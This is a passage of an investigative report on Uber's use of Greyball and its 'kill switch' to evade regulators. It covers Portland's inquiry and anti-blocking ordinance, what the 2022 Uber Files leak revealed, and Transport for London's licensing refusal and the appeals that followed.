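The bureau sent a questionnaire to 60 agencies that regulated ride-hailing elsewhere in the United States, and 17 replied. They included regulators in Chicago, San Francisco, Seattle, Denver and Austin, as well as the Philadelphia Parking Authority. Seven of the 17 had suspected a company of using Greyball or similar software against them, and four said they had evidence.

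The evidence was mostly weak. One agency only had the impression that drivers took twice as long to reach regulators during undercover inspections. The others believed that the app had blocked or deceived their inspectors or police officers. Portland's own officers could have reported roughly the same thing before Uber's admission. The bureau did not publish the agencies' individual answers, so the survey is not enough to confirm that Uber used Greyball in any particular city.

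The replies also do not establish that a quarter of American regulators had evidence of evasion. Agencies that suspected something had more reason to reply, and the 43 that did not reply may have had nothing to report. Agencies also read a description of Greyball in the questionnaire, as software designed to block regulators, before answering whether they had suspected such blocking. An official who had read the news in March could easily have reinterpreted an old failed request as evasion.

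On the other hand, several of the ten agencies that had never suspected evasion may never have looked for it. Some agencies could not have noticed Greyball even if Uber had used it against them. Only eight of the 17 did street inspections, and one of those checked only that cars displayed the company's markings. Only seven collected any data from the companies. Two of these said they had a procedure for verifying it, but the bureau judged from their comments that they did very little analysis.

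The bureau concluded from these replies that Portland had a well-developed system by comparison, with tools to identify attempts to evade regulators. Portland did inspect far more cars than most agencies. It had done more than 3,500 inspections in about two years, while the agencies that gave annual figures reported between about 100 and 240 a year. But the bureau was assessing its own work, and Portland learned from a newspaper how Uber had evaded its officers.

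### The subpoena

Uber had answered only some of the city's questions. It had not handed over the software, the playbook that Isaac described, or any policies explaining whom it blocked and why. The bureau wrote that this cast doubt on Uber's commitment to the city's rules. Saltzman told Willamette Week that Uber "seemed to indicate" there was no playbook, but that he remained sceptical.

Uber had also worded its assurances narrowly. In background information for reporters, it said it had not used Greyball since 2014 "with respect to regulators in Portland", which left open whether it had used the tool on anyone else. Thomas Perrelli, one of its lawyers, went further in the letter of 21 April, writing that Uber still used the technology for marketing and drivers' safety but had not used it since 2014 to exclude anyone in Portland from a ride. The city could not verify this without the records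 Uber was withholding.

On 10 May 2017 the council voted unanimously to subpoena the missing records from Uber. City of Portland's *Resolution No. 37284* listed what was missing, including the criteria by which Uber decided whom to block. The only earlier council subpoena anyone could remember was issued about ten years before, in a dispute with an electricity company. The council also amended the city code that day to clarify how subpoenas would work. If Uber neither complied nor persuaded a judge to quash the subpoena, the city would have to ask a court to enforce it.

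The Portland Mercury reported that some officials privately admitted they were not sure what they would do with the software if they got it. Their doubt was reasonable, because the source code could have shown them what a tag did but not whom Uber had tagged. They needed the list of accounts and a log of when Uber had added and removed each tag to find that out.

Saltzman closed the inquiry on 14 September 2017. He said that Uber had complied with the subpoena and that the city now had "a greater understanding" of how far the company had used Greyball in Portland. According to *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber*, he told Monahan that the city did not believe Uber was greyballing regulators or customers, and that the company had adopted policies against using the tool on regulators.

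This conclusion rests on more evidence than the April report, because by then the city had seen documents that Uber had first refused to supply. Outsiders cannot judge how much more, because Saltzman did not say in his statement whether the city had found a playbook or whether the new material had changed any of the figures, and the report the city released with his announcement was the one from April.

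The city imposed no penalty for Greyball. Uber had already paid about $67,000 in fines for operating illegally in December 2014, and before the audit began, Saltzman had ruled out pursuing the company for that period. An Uber spokesman told reporters the company was "pleased the investigation was closed", according to Fortune.

### The rule against blocking officials

In April 2015, Portland first licensed Uber and Lyft under temporary rules that explicitly prohibited companies from blocking officials or denying them the use of their apps. Uber's refusals in December 2014 came before the ban.

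The ban seems to have become less explicit when the council replaced the temporary rules. The City of Portland's *Private For-Hire Transportation Regulations* of December 2015 required companies to submit to audits and to accept any ride request, so refusing to carry an inspector would presumably have been a violation. But the section that now contains the ban did not include it then. In its 2017 report, the bureau recommended stronger language to make clear that any attempt to deceive or evade officials would lead to fines, suspension or the loss of a permit. It recommended the same penalties for discriminating against riders by race, gender or postcode, and asked for more enforcement staff and for technology to capture the companies' data in real time.

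The council acted on the first of these in May 2018, when it debated an ordinance that the Northwest Labor Press (2018) said would make Greyball "explicitly illegal". Alejandro Chouza, Uber's new general manager for the region, told the commissioners at the hearing that the company had "made missteps here". The council passed *Ordinance No. 188972* (City of Portland, 2018) on 30 May, and it took effect on 29 June.

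The new clause prohibits companies and drivers from "blocking or altering the presentation of any information" in their apps to city employees who enforce the rules, and from denying them access. It is still in the code (City of Portland's *16.40.020 Chapter Applies to All Companies, Drivers, and Vehicles*). It would cover a map full of ghost cars, an empty map and a refused request. It does not mention sending officials better drivers than other people get, the trick the bureau had designed its airport comparison to detect.

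The fines are small for a company of Uber's size. A first violation costs $1,250, a second $2,500 and a third $5,000, if they occur within three years (City of Portland's *16.40.930 Civil Penalties and Penalty Table*). The city can also suspend or revoke the company's permit, which is a far greater threat to a business that had more than 325,000 riders in the Portland area by March 2017. Uber had no permit in December 2014, so that threat would have meant little then.

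The city made less progress in detecting violations of the ban. The code required Uber and Lyft to report rides cancelled by customers separately from those cancelled by the company or driver. Inspectors who suspected another Greyball would want those figures. The companies had not separated them since 2017, according to the Portland City Auditor's *Transportation Bureau has implemented most audit recommendations for private for hire vehicles* (2020). The bureau asked them for the missing data in February 2020.

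## What the leaked emails of 2022 added

Isaac's 2017 article relied on unnamed employees. In July 2022, the Uber Files made public some of the messages that named managers had sent one another about Greyball. The files are a leak of more than 124,000 emails, texts, presentations and other company records from 2013 to 2017. The Guardian obtained the records and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a nonprofit newsroom in Washington, and with 42 other media organisations.

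Mark MacGann identified himself as the source in an interview with the Guardian a day after the first stories appeared on 10 July. He had been Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, and had overseen its relations with governments in more than 40 countries, according to ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files*.

Most of the archive remains private because ICIJ does not release personal data in bulk. Readers usually see only a sentence or two from each email, chosen by a journalist, without the rest of the exchange. One exception is the report of a French parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), which has an annex of nearly 140 pages of documents from the whistleblower.

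Kalanick's spokeswoman, Devon Spurgeon, questioned whether many of the documents were authentic and complained that ICIJ had refused to let her side review them. The complaint about access is reasonable, but the documents are very probably genuine. Uber's published statement did not dispute them, and one of the managers quoted in them expressed regret for some of the tactics. Two Dutch officials also confirmed that the authorities had arrested an Uber employee in April 2015, as one of the emails described.

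### What managers wrote about officials

The most specific message about a single official comes from Germany. The Washington Post described it in a report that the Sun Journal also ran. In 2014 an official in Munich rode with several Uber drivers, and the company expected them to receive letters accusing them of carrying passengers without the right paperwork. That September, Cornelius Schmahl, an operations manager, wrote that the official "drove with 4 other drivers before we were able to Greyball/ban".

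Schmahl wrote this about three months before Uber used Greyball in Portland, so Portland was not the first place where Uber's staff thought of using the tool on an official. They were too late in Munich, because the official had already gathered evidence against several drivers. Schmahl wrote "Greyball/ban", so it is unclear which of the two Uber used.

In an October 2014 email, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, then Uber's regional general manager for Western Europe, preferred greyballing users to banning them, because a greyballed user would probably think "that there's just no supply out there", while a banned user would know he had been banned. Closing officials' accounts would also have kept them out of Uber's cars. His preference for greyballing is the clearest evidence in the leak that a senior manager wanted officials to believe something false.

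Gore-Coty's reasoning also helps answer a question Isaac left open, how Uber chose between an empty map and one full of ghost cars. Users who saw ghost cars would not conclude that there was no supply, so Gore-Coty must have had the empty map in mind. The Washington Post likewise said Greyball falsely showed that no rides were available nearby, while ICIJ described phantom cars that never arrived. Uber probably used both versions, as Isaac had reported.

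Gore-Coty also told staff in 2014 that somebody had compiled the tactics "to fight enforcement" in a "very good playbook", according to ICIJ. This supports Isaac's report that Uber had a playbook, which Portland's transportation commissioner had understood Uber to deny. But they may be different documents, because Isaac described instructions for using Greyball, and ICIJ did not report whether the playbook Gore-Coty mentioned covered the tool. Gore-Coty did not answer ICIJ's questions about it.

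In January 2015, as Danish transport authorities began to investigate Uber, an internal email proposed "Blackout geofences around main police stations". Isaac had described the geofence as a way to spot individual officials who kept opening the app, but in Denmark, Uber's staff wanted to use it on everyone inside the boundary. People in or near a police station would see the Greyball version of the app, which Uber sometimes called "Fake View". According to ICIJ, they could not use the app successfully unless an Uber employee had cleared them.

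With such a geofence, Uber would not have to identify anyone. An officer at the station could not get around it by buying a new phone, but he could by walking a few streets away. The geofence would also block other people nearby, such as a burglary victim trying to get home after giving a statement. It is unclear whether Uber ever switched the Danish geofences on. ICIJ wrote in its main report that staff "discussed" them, but in its overview of the investigation it listed them among the tactics Uber used and wrote that they made the app useless near police stations in Denmark.

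### The Brussels mystery shoppers

Uber arrived in Brussels in February 2014 and was soon in conflict with the city's government and taxi industry, according to Belga News Agency's *Uber files in Belgium*. In January 2015 it received a tip that the authorities were planning a crackdown. They had hired companies to recruit "mystery shoppers", who would pose as customers and order rides so that officials could impound the cars on arrival.

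Uber would have had difficulty recognising mystery shoppers from the signals that Isaac described, because hired members of the public had no reason to carry a police credit union card or to sit in a government office opening and closing the app. Uber therefore planned to have employees sign up as shoppers under false names, hoping that the recruiters would alert them to the next operation.

Accounts differ on whether Uber carried out this plan. ICIJ wrote that Uber "discussed" telling staff to sign up, and Belga News Agency also called it a plan. The Washington Post wrote that Uber had employees pose as shoppers to disrupt the operation, but quoted no message from anyone who had done so. Uber clearly considered infiltrating the operation, but it is less certain that the company recruited any employees to do it.

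The Post also described simpler measures. Uber blocked newly registered users from ordering cars and used a geofence to screen rides in the area of the crackdown. It told employees to advise drivers who got a suspicious request to circle around or claim to be stuck in traffic. Staff planned to follow events on "Heaven", an internal system that showed trips across an area in real time.

Blocking every new user is a crude way to keep out officials. In the invented city with 20,000 new accounts, 20 of them held by officials, it would stop all 20 but also turn away 19,980 ordinary riders. A young company that depended on new customers could perhaps bear that during a crackdown, but not for months.

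In Brussels, Uber wanted real drivers to stall on purpose. An inspector waiting for a stalling driver would have much the same experience as one shown a false map, without any change to the app. Portland's inspectors could not tell a ghost car from a wary driver. Nothing ties the Brussels advice to Portland, but it is another reason not to attribute every failed ride to software.

Neither ICIJ nor the Post reported how many shoppers got a ride or how many cars the authorities impounded. A Brussels parliamentary committee later examined the leak and found no illegal practices by members of the city's government and no illegal lobbying by Uber or the taxi firms, according to Belga News Agency's *Uber Files committee finds no illegal practices by Brussels government members*. Those findings do not settle whether Uber acted lawfully towards the inspectors.

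### How strong the evidence is for each country

The news organisations listed different countries, and for several of them they quoted no message at all.

| Country | Who reported that Uber used the false app there | Most specific message or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Guardian | September 2014: Schmahl on the Munich official |
| Belgium | The Guardian, ICIJ | January 2015: measures against the mystery shoppers |
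| Denmark | The Guardian, ICIJ | January 2015: geofences around police stations |
| Netherlands, Spain | The Guardian, ICIJ | Executives discussed Greyball; no message tied to a particular official |
| Russia, Bulgaria | ICIJ | None quoted |
| Italy | The New York Times, which withdrew it in 2017 | Executives discussed Greyball |
| France | The New York Times, for Paris | January 2016: texts about an alternative app |

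The evidence is strongest for Germany, Belgium and Denmark, because readers can match the messages to a particular official or investigation. For Russia and Bulgaria, readers must rely on ICIJ's statement that the documents support the claim. That statement carries some weight because ICIJ had the records and a fact checker, but outsiders cannot tell whether Uber blocked one official there or hundreds.

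The Post reported that executives considered Greyball while brainstorming ways to dodge the authorities in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. This may explain why the first version of the New York Times article included Italy. One of Isaac's sources could have remembered the discussion, or seen a document about it, without knowing whether Uber had gone ahead.

In January 2016, Uber managers in France discussed the pros and cons of building an alternative version of the app. "Point is more to avoid enforcement," wrote Thibaud Simphal, then Uber's general manager for the country. Uber was still considering whether to build this version, so it is unlikely to have been Greyball, which had already existed for more than a year.

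Besides the question of whether Uber's drivers were licensed, the European cases raised the question of whether Uber could lawfully gather and use police officers' personal data. Leiden University (2022) reported that Bart Custers, a professor of law and data science, told the BBC that Uber may have acted unlawfully in doing so. If he is right, Uber may have broken the law by compiling information on an officer, even if it never showed the officer a false map.

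### The kill switch

The leak contained more detail about a different tool, the "kill switch", which Uber used when officials came to its offices. It cut the office's computers off from Uber's servers, so investigators who seized a laptop could not read the company's files or even retrieve email. Bloomberg had first reported the tool in 2018. The Washington Post reported that its code name was Ripley and counted more than a dozen times that Uber had discussed or used it, in at least six countries.

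Managers in the local office usually asked for the switch, and executives in San Francisco typically gave the final order. Uber's technicians operated it from San Francisco and from a site in Denmark. Two former employees told the Post that this arrangement protected local staff from the police, who might otherwise accuse them of obstruction or force them to restore access.

The emails record several raids almost minute by minute. When French inspectors arrived at the Paris office in November 2014, Zac de Kievit, a European legal executive, wrote "Please kill access now", copying in Kalanick and Yoo, the general counsel. Cutting access took 13 minutes. During a raid in Amsterdam in April 2015, Kalanick gave the order himself, writing "Please hit the kill switch ASAP". De Kievit told colleagues on 10 April that the Dutch authorities had arrested him and were charging him with obstruction of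 justice. A Dutch prosecutor later said that the case against an Uber employee arrested that month, whom he did not name, had ended in a settlement.

ICIJ listed France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary as places where Uber used the switch during raids. When investigators searched the Brussels office in March 2015, staff were too late to use it, according to Belga News Agency. Uber may have used it there on another occasion, though.

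Greyball showed officials a false version of Uber's app, while the kill switch withheld existing records. Investigators facing two dozen blank screens knew they were missing something and could ask a judge for more. Bloomberg reported that in at least one case Uber handed over the records after the authorities produced a second warrant, and former employees told the Post that the company generally supplied specific documents on request.

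Greyball falsified what officials saw. An inspector looking at an empty map had no reason to think that Uber was hiding anything. A second warrant could not recover the evidence he had sought, because the ride that would have produced it never took place. At best, he could later obtain Uber's log of the requests it had refused, as Portland did after more than two years.

Uber's staff sometimes pretended to cooperate while withholding information. During another Paris raid, in July 2015, they failed to disconnect Gore-Coty's laptop, and police began browsing it. Simphal asked colleagues whether to let the police continue or to block them and risk arrest. De Kievit suggested handing over the computer while "in the background we cut access". An investigator would have thought Uber was cooperating, much as an inspector shown an empty map would have thought no cars were free.

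Some lawyers whom the Post consulted said that a company may cut access before officials present papers entitling them to particular documents, but that doing so afterwards could break national laws. Uber said that it had shut down machines mainly to stop investigators from seeing more than they were entitled to. No prosecutor charged the company with obstruction.

In July 2023, the French inquiry confirmed that Uber had used the kill switch, ICIJ reported. A record from the Assemblée nationale describes the kill switch as a button in Casper, a program that Uber used to escape checks by consumer-protection and labour inspectors. The Post described Casper as an addition to the kill switch, adapted by Uber from a commercial remote-control suite. Whichever description is right, Casper could cut off a computer even after the authorities had taken it away.

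### How Uber and its former managers replied

Uber did not defend Greyball in 2022. In the company's public reply, *Statement on the ICIJ Investigation*, its head of public affairs, Hazelbaker (2022), acknowledged mistakes before 2017 and wrote that Uber would not "make excuses for past behavior", but she mentioned neither Greyball nor the kill switch. She was more specific with reporters, telling the Post that Uber had not used Greyball since 2017. She also said that software for protecting lost laptops "should never have been used to thwart legitimate regulatory actions".

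Dara Khosrowshahi, who succeeded Kalanick in 2017, testified under oath to the French inquiry on 25 May 2023. The chairman asked him whether practices such as the kill switch had continued. Khosrowshahi did not address the question in his opening statement, in which he said he was not there to defend past errors, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023).

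Kalanick's spokeswoman, Spurgeon, told the Post that Kalanick had never authorised or directed the use of Greyball "for any illegal purpose", and that Uber had designed the program to protect drivers from attacks by taxi drivers. The denial is narrow, because it would still be true if he had approved blocking officials in the belief that this was legal. Her explanation also does not fit the Munich email. Uber expected its drivers to receive stern letters because of the official's rides, and the Post reported no sign that anyone feared an attack from him.

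Spurgeon also said that Kalanick "did not create, direct or oversee" the systems for cutting access during raids, and that Uber's lawyers had approved every decision about their use. In the Amsterdam email, Kalanick ordered a subordinate to use such a system, which is hard to reconcile with her denial unless she meant only that he had not designed or managed it.

Gore-Coty, who by 2022 ran Uber's food-delivery business, expressed regret for some of the tactics and said he had been "young and inexperienced" and had too often followed superiors with questionable ethics. That may be true of much of what he did, but his email of October 2014 reads as his own opinion, which he introduced with "It feels to me". Simphal said he had dealt with public authorities in good faith, and that Uber had publicly acknowledged practices that did not comply with countries' rules. A French court had convicted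 both men of complicity in operating an illegal transport service and fined them.

Schmahl answered the Post with a picture of a quotation, sometimes misattributed to Thomas Jefferson, about the duty to disobey unjust laws. He was the only named manager who came close to defending what he had done. De Kievit did not respond.

Yoo said her team's policies for safeguarding data were never meant to prevent cooperation with regulators, and that she would have stopped any illegal conduct she learned of. A former Uber lawyer in Europe told the Post that colleagues had warned her about the kill switch and that she had more or less ignored them. MacGann said that whenever he was involved with the switch, he was following express orders from San Francisco.

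### How the emails compare with the 2017 account

The emails confirm the most important thing Isaac's sources told him, that Uber knowingly used Greyball on officials. They are better evidence than the employees' memories because managers wrote them at the time, under their own names, to colleagues who already knew about the tool. They also make it less likely that employees with a grievance exaggerated.

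The leaked emails provide weaker support for Isaac's report that Uber's lawyers approved Greyball. The Post found that the legal department in San Francisco knew of the kill switch in at least some cases, but it reported no similar message about Greyball. Similarly, Kalanick's order to cut off the Amsterdam office is in writing, but neither ICIJ nor the Post quoted an order from him to greyball an official.

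The Post's account of the tool's origin also differs from Isaac's. Isaac's sources had emphasised the protection of drivers. In the Post's account, a former executive said that Uber built Greyball to limit scammers' access to the app and at times used it to frustrate violent opponents hunting for drivers. Former employees said that operations executives then took control of the program and used it against the government. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same tool, but both come from former staff with reason to make its origin sound respectable, and the Post quoted no document showing which is right.

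MacGann's job limits what the leak can establish. A lobbyist would see messages about a crackdown or an angry ministry, but would have little reason to receive an engineer's log of tagged accounts. He worked on Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so the fact that these reports barely mention Greyball in Asia or the United States is not evidence against Isaac's examples there. Even in Europe, Uber could have routinely blocked officials in a city without anyone emailing him about it.

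He also took part in some of these events. In July 2015 he advised the Paris staff to play dumb while Uber cut off their computers. Journalists published that message, so he evidently did not remove everything that embarrassed him, but outsiders cannot know what he left out. Readers can use the archive to confirm that a colleague sent a particular email, but not to judge how common such emails were, because one executive chose what it contains.

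The leak therefore did not show how widely Uber used Greyball. Uber gave Portland counts of tagged accounts and refused ride requests, but neither ICIJ nor the Post gave either count for any European city.

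## What came out in London's licensing case

Uber had to answer questions about Greyball while seeking a licence to keep operating in London. Nobody has shown that it used the tool against officials in Britain. But Transport for London (TfL) can license a private-hire operator only if it is satisfied that the operator is "fit and proper", so it wanted to know what Uber's London managers had known about the tool's use abroad. TfL had great difficulty finding this out.

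### Why conduct abroad counted

The Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998 does not define "fit and proper". In its written argument for Uber's later appeal, Transport for London cited a ruling by Lord Bingham that the phrase "takes its colour from the context". Under another of his rulings, a licensing authority may rely on anything that a reasonable and fair-minded decision maker would. In a case about three London casinos that had lost their licences, judges held that past misconduct was still relevant after new owners had replaced the whole management.

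The licence belonged to a subsidiary, Uber London Limited. Its lawyers accepted in the *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018) that the court could consider what other Uber companies had done if it might affect how the London business was run. TfL had good reason to ask about those companies, because some of the people in charge in London also had responsibilities in other countries.

Uber had less to hide from inspectors in London than in Portland because it had held a London licence since May 2012 and used licensed drivers and cars. An officer who ordered a ride would normally have met a licensed driver, so it is easier to believe that Uber never greyballed officials there.

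*First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (Elvidge, 2018), the sworn evidence of Uber's general manager for the UK and Ireland, gives the fullest account of the company's dealings with TfL, though Elvidge had not written most of the letters he described. The lawyers' skeleton arguments, which outline each side's case for the judge, are advocacy, but they also record what Uber conceded. The judges' findings are the most authoritative source, although they have less to do with Greyball than the other documents do.

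### Six months of letters

Uber applied to renew its licence for five years on 28 February 2017, three days before Isaac's article appeared. The application named Jo Bertram, the head of Uber's northern European business, as the company's representative. Uber did not approach TfL after the article came out, and TfL wrote to the company two weeks later.

| TfL's letter (2017) | What TfL asked | Reply |
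|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Whether Uber could use Greyball in London, where and why it had used it, and whether its use of personal data was lawful | 24 March: Bertram was confident that Uber had not used it to evade officials in the UK; an investigation had begun |
| 16 May | Five questions, including who was investigating and what they had found | 18 May: a short reply that did not name the investigators |
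| 26 May | Six more questions about the investigation | 13 June: a holding letter. 30 June: the investigators had found no evidence of interference with enforcement in London |
| 20 July | Nine questions, including what senior London staff knew about misuse abroad | 4 August: some had been party to messages about it; Uber did not name them |
| 22 August | More about two of these people, and whether there would be a report | 27 August: more about Bertram and another director, but not the countries involved |

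Uber's parent company chose Jenner & Block, an American law firm, to carry out the investigation. The firm interviewed five people about London, including Elvidge, and gave TfL their names and its own conclusions but no details of the interviews. TfL did not dispute the firm's finding that Uber had not used Greyball, or any other method, to impede enforcement in London.

Uber did use Greyball in Britain for other purposes. In November 2017, it gave TfL a breakdown of every tag Jenner & Block had found in the UK, including London, and said that none was illegitimate. Portland's council had needed a subpoena to pursue similar records. Elvidge did not say whether the breakdown identified the account holders. If it did not, TfL could not have checked for itself whether any of them were officials.

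Bertram's assurance of 24 March may well have been accurate, but TfL had also asked about the rest of the world. Only two years earlier, she had taken part in discussions about using Greyball against enforcement abroad, and TfL did not learn of them until August. Elvidge did not say whether Bertram had forgotten the discussions or thought them irrelevant.

On 26 May, TfL gave Uber a four-month licence so that TfL could continue its inquiries, which also gave Uber time to provide better answers. TfL still considered the company fit and proper at that point.

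Elvidge partly blamed Uber's structure. He said its global support teams coordinated the approach to regulators, and that Jenner & Block never told him or Uber London what the other interviewees had said. He had an obvious interest in distancing himself from the letters. But if he was right, Uber London stood to lose its licence without controlling the investigation or its own replies, which would have given TfL another reason to worry.

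### What Bertram wrote

The messages about enforcement abroad came from four email threads in 2015. Uber employees outside the UK and Ireland had raised concerns about the treatment of drivers on UberPOP, a service in which people drove their own cars. According to Jenner & Block, competitors appeared to be entrapping drivers, or local police were acting inappropriately, and the employees considered Greyball as one solution.

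Elvidge quoted one sentence from these threads. Bertram was responding to a report that police had been stopping drivers and had twisted one driver's arm to make him log in to the app. If the police were finding cars by looking at the app or booking rides, she wrote, "I would definitely be more aggressive on closing down the view and/or greyballing". Elvidge paraphrased the condition, so Bertram's exact wording of it is unknown.

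Elvidge, who first saw the emails in late October 2017, told the court that the sentence could reasonably be read to mean that Bertram approved, "at least in principle", of using Greyball against overly aggressive law enforcement. Transport for London said that Helen Chapman, its interim director of licensing, considered this the only reasonable interpretation.

The two witnesses largely agreed, but on the evidence of this sentence, Chapman's reading is better. Elvidge allowed for a more innocent reading but did not offer one, and it is hard to think of one that fits the words. He also made Bertram's position sound more defensive than it was. She was responding to a report of violence, but the condition she set was that police were using the app to find cars. Portland's inspectors had also used it that way, without violence.

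The sentence does not show that anyone acted on Bertram's view. Jenner & Block found that she had not tagged any accounts or told anyone else to, and that she did not know the outcome of the discussions. The firm also found no evidence that she had authorised such use, but that depends on what counts as authorisation. It wrote that employees had "escalated" their concerns, which suggests she was senior to them, and a junior manager could easily have taken her reply as permission.

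Jenner & Block had told TfL that Bertram took part in such discussions on "a handful of occasions". TfL objected that this was vague. Elvidge agreed that it could be read that way but did not believe anyone had meant to obscure her role. Bertram could have explained the emails herself, but she was not one of the three witnesses Uber called.

Three other London managers had received copies of the emails and were still at the company in June 2018. The head of policy and the head of communications apparently said they did not know what Greyball was, although the sentence reporting this in TfL's argument is missing the word "not". The legal director, Matthew Wilson, had known that Uber had techniques against misuse of its app, potentially including misuse by customers who worked for regulators. Uber said nobody had asked him for advice on using them and he had given none.

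Isaac's sources had said that Uber's lawyers approved Greyball. Wilson's position does not confirm this, but it shows how a company lawyer could know about such a tool without giving a formal opinion on it. It also shows that someone at Uber had classed an inspector ordering a ride as misuse of the app.

Bertram left the London business soon after TfL began asking about her. Uber listed her as a director in its second renewal application on 18 August 2017. She resigned as a director on 30 August and gave up her remaining London role in September. Chapman concluded that this "rapid turnaround" was a direct response to TfL's questions.

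### The refusal

Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew Uber's licence on 22 September 2017. Its public statement listed four examples of a lack of corporate responsibility. Three concerned the reporting of serious crimes, drivers' medical certificates and drivers' criminal-record checks. The fourth was Uber's "approach to explaining the use of Greyball in London". TfL also concluded that Uber had given it false information in 2014 about how the company accepted bookings.

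The Greyball ground was therefore mainly about Uber's lack of openness. TfL did not accuse the company of using Greyball on London's inspectors. Elvidge divided the criticism in TfL's decision letter into three parts: that Uber had failed to be proactive, open and transparent about the tool, that senior officers in London had known it might be used to impede enforcement abroad, and that Uber had acted only in response to events.

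Lawyers later described the ground more broadly. *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), from Brick Court Chambers, where TfL's barristers practised, gives as one factor that Uber companies had used Greyball to evade enforcement in countries for which London directors were also responsible. On that wording, the use abroad itself counted against Uber. TfL's public statement and Uber's skeleton argument both point to the narrower ground, so it is the safer description. Because TfL had several grounds, it is unclear whether it would have refused the licence over Greyball alone.

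Uber initially attacked the decision. Elvidge said the company would go to court immediately and cited an "independent review" of Greyball, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Transport for London decides not to renew Uber London's private hire licence*. That description overstated the review's independence, since Uber's parent had picked the law firm and the firm had not shown TfL its interviews. Uber also launched a public campaign that gathered almost a million signatures.

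The head of Uber's European operations, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, emailed employees to defend the company's practices in the UK, and mentioned Greyball. Company officials then clarified that Uber may have used the tool in Britain, but only for legitimate reasons, according to Business Insider's *Uber exec says it never used its notorious 'Greyball' tech*. Three years earlier, Gore-Coty had written the email in which he said he preferred greyballing to bans.

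### What Uber conceded

Uber appealed to Westminster Magistrates' Court on 13 October 2017 and could keep operating until the court decided. The appeal was a complete rehearing, so the judge had to decide whether the refusal was wrong on the evidence available at the hearing, not whether it had been wrong when TfL made it. Uber could therefore admit everything TfL had said about 2017 and still win by showing that it had changed.

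Uber was still contesting TfL's complaints in January 2018, but in his statement of 26 February, Elvidge broadly accepted the criticisms about openness and about what senior officers had known. He did not entirely accept the criticism that Uber had merely reacted, arguing that a company should not be blamed for being willing to fix its shortcomings. He wrote that Uber should have been "more proactive, open and transparent", and that he very much regretted how it had communicated with its regulator.

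By June, Uber's lawyers had gone further, writing that Uber London Limited "now fully accepts that the Decision was justified" and that its initial public reaction had been wrong.

This admission deserves slightly less weight than most self-damaging admissions, because showing remorse was also Uber's best argument for getting its licence back. But the letters support it. Elvidge gave specific examples of information Uber could have provided but did not, such as the name of the law firm, and Chapman independently described the correspondence as frustrating.

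The concession also covered only how Uber had dealt with TfL. Uber's lawyers still wrote of "potential misuse" in other countries and of allegations in the American media, although Uber had admitted more than a year earlier that it blocked officials in Portland. London's court papers are therefore unreliable on what Uber did abroad, even where Uber was frank in them about what it had failed to tell TfL.

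Uber pointed to several changes as proof that it had reformed. It had banned the use of such tags against officials and was shutting the tool down. It had appointed an independent chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, to the London company's board. A new protocol allowed that board to report concerns to TfL without asking the parent company. The protocol would have helped in 2017 only if the board had known what to report.

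TfL was not fully convinced. By then it regarded Greyball as a past matter, but it learned only in January 2018 that Uber companies abroad had used Ripley to lock computers when officials visited. Chapman thought the new culture would take time to establish.

### The judgments of 2018 and 2019

Emma Arbuthnot, the chief magistrate of England and Wales, heard the appeal on 25 and 26 June 2018 and gave her judgment on the second day. She found that Uber London had not been fit and proper when TfL refused the licence "and in the months that followed", but that it had since provided evidence that it now was. Her first finding went beyond Uber's concession because it covered some of the time after the refusal, when Uber was already trying to repair the relationship. Two High Court judges later quoted her findings in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court* (Burnett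 and Supperstone, 2019).

Arbuthnot gave Uber a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years; Uber had first asked for 18 months. She attached conditions that the two sides had agreed, including a requirement that independent reviewers check whether Uber's compliance systems worked. Uber also had to pay TfL's costs. Fortune (2018) reported that she blamed some of the company's troubles on the "rather gung-ho attitude" of those who had been running it.

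One condition dealt directly with Greyball. According to Davies and Bhuiyan, Uber promised to tell TfL about occasions when its London staff had known the company was using the tool, and later said it had done so. The condition addressed a problem from 2017, when TfL had to press Uber for the same kind of information through a series of letters.

In the findings that Burnett and Supperstone quoted, Arbuthnot did not single out Greyball or choose between Elvidge's and Chapman's readings of Bertram's email. She had little need to, because Uber no longer defended its past conduct and TfL was neutral on whether Uber should get a licence, although TfL's lawyers questioned Uber's witnesses.

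Sadiq Khan announced that Uber had been "put on probation" (Mayor of London, 2018). The United Cabbies Group, which represents taxi drivers, argued in the High Court that Arbuthnot had been wrong to do this, because the law does not allow a licence for a company that may become fit later. The judges, Burnett and Supperstone, agreed that she had no power to grant such a licence, but held that she had found Uber fit at the time of the hearing. They also rejected a claim of bias based on her husband's business links. A client of a firm he advised was reportedly a major investor in Uber, and Arbuthnot said she had not known about the investment.

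### The second refusal and the leak

TfL refused Uber a licence again on 25 November 2019, and the company appealed again. *Reasons*, Westminster Magistrates' Court's judgment of 28 September 2020, does not mention Greyball. The central issue was passengers' safety. Unauthorised people had used other drivers' accounts for 14,788 trips, and some drivers had been working without valid insurance. The judge, Tanweer Ikram, gave Uber an 18-month licence.

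Ikram's silence on Greyball does not clear Uber, since neither side had asked him about it. But Uber's openness was again at issue, because it had given TfL the impression that it had fixed the fault that let people use other drivers' accounts, when it had not. Ikram found Uber's communication inadequate but put the error down to "misplaced optimism" and found no attempt to conceal the problem.

The 2022 leak raised a question about the earlier appeal. In December 2017, TfL had asked for proof that Uber London was free of improper influence from those responsible for misusing Greyball abroad. When Elvidge gave his statement in February 2018, he reported directly to Gore-Coty, who was then responsible for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Uber's lawyers told the court that the executive in that post had endorsed the protocol meant to protect Uber London's independence.

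Elvidge described Bertram's emails in his statement but did not mention Gore-Coty's October 2014 email, which was at least as damaging. Had TfL seen that email, it would have had good reason to ask whether replacing Bertram was enough. After the leak, the drivers' union ADCU argued that keeping Gore-Coty had directly violated the conditions of Uber's licence (Computer Weekly's *Drivers union calls for immediate dismissal of Uber executive*). No court has ruled on that claim, and neither the condition on independent reviews nor the one on notifying TfL required Uber to dismiss anyone.

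## How Uber justified Greyball

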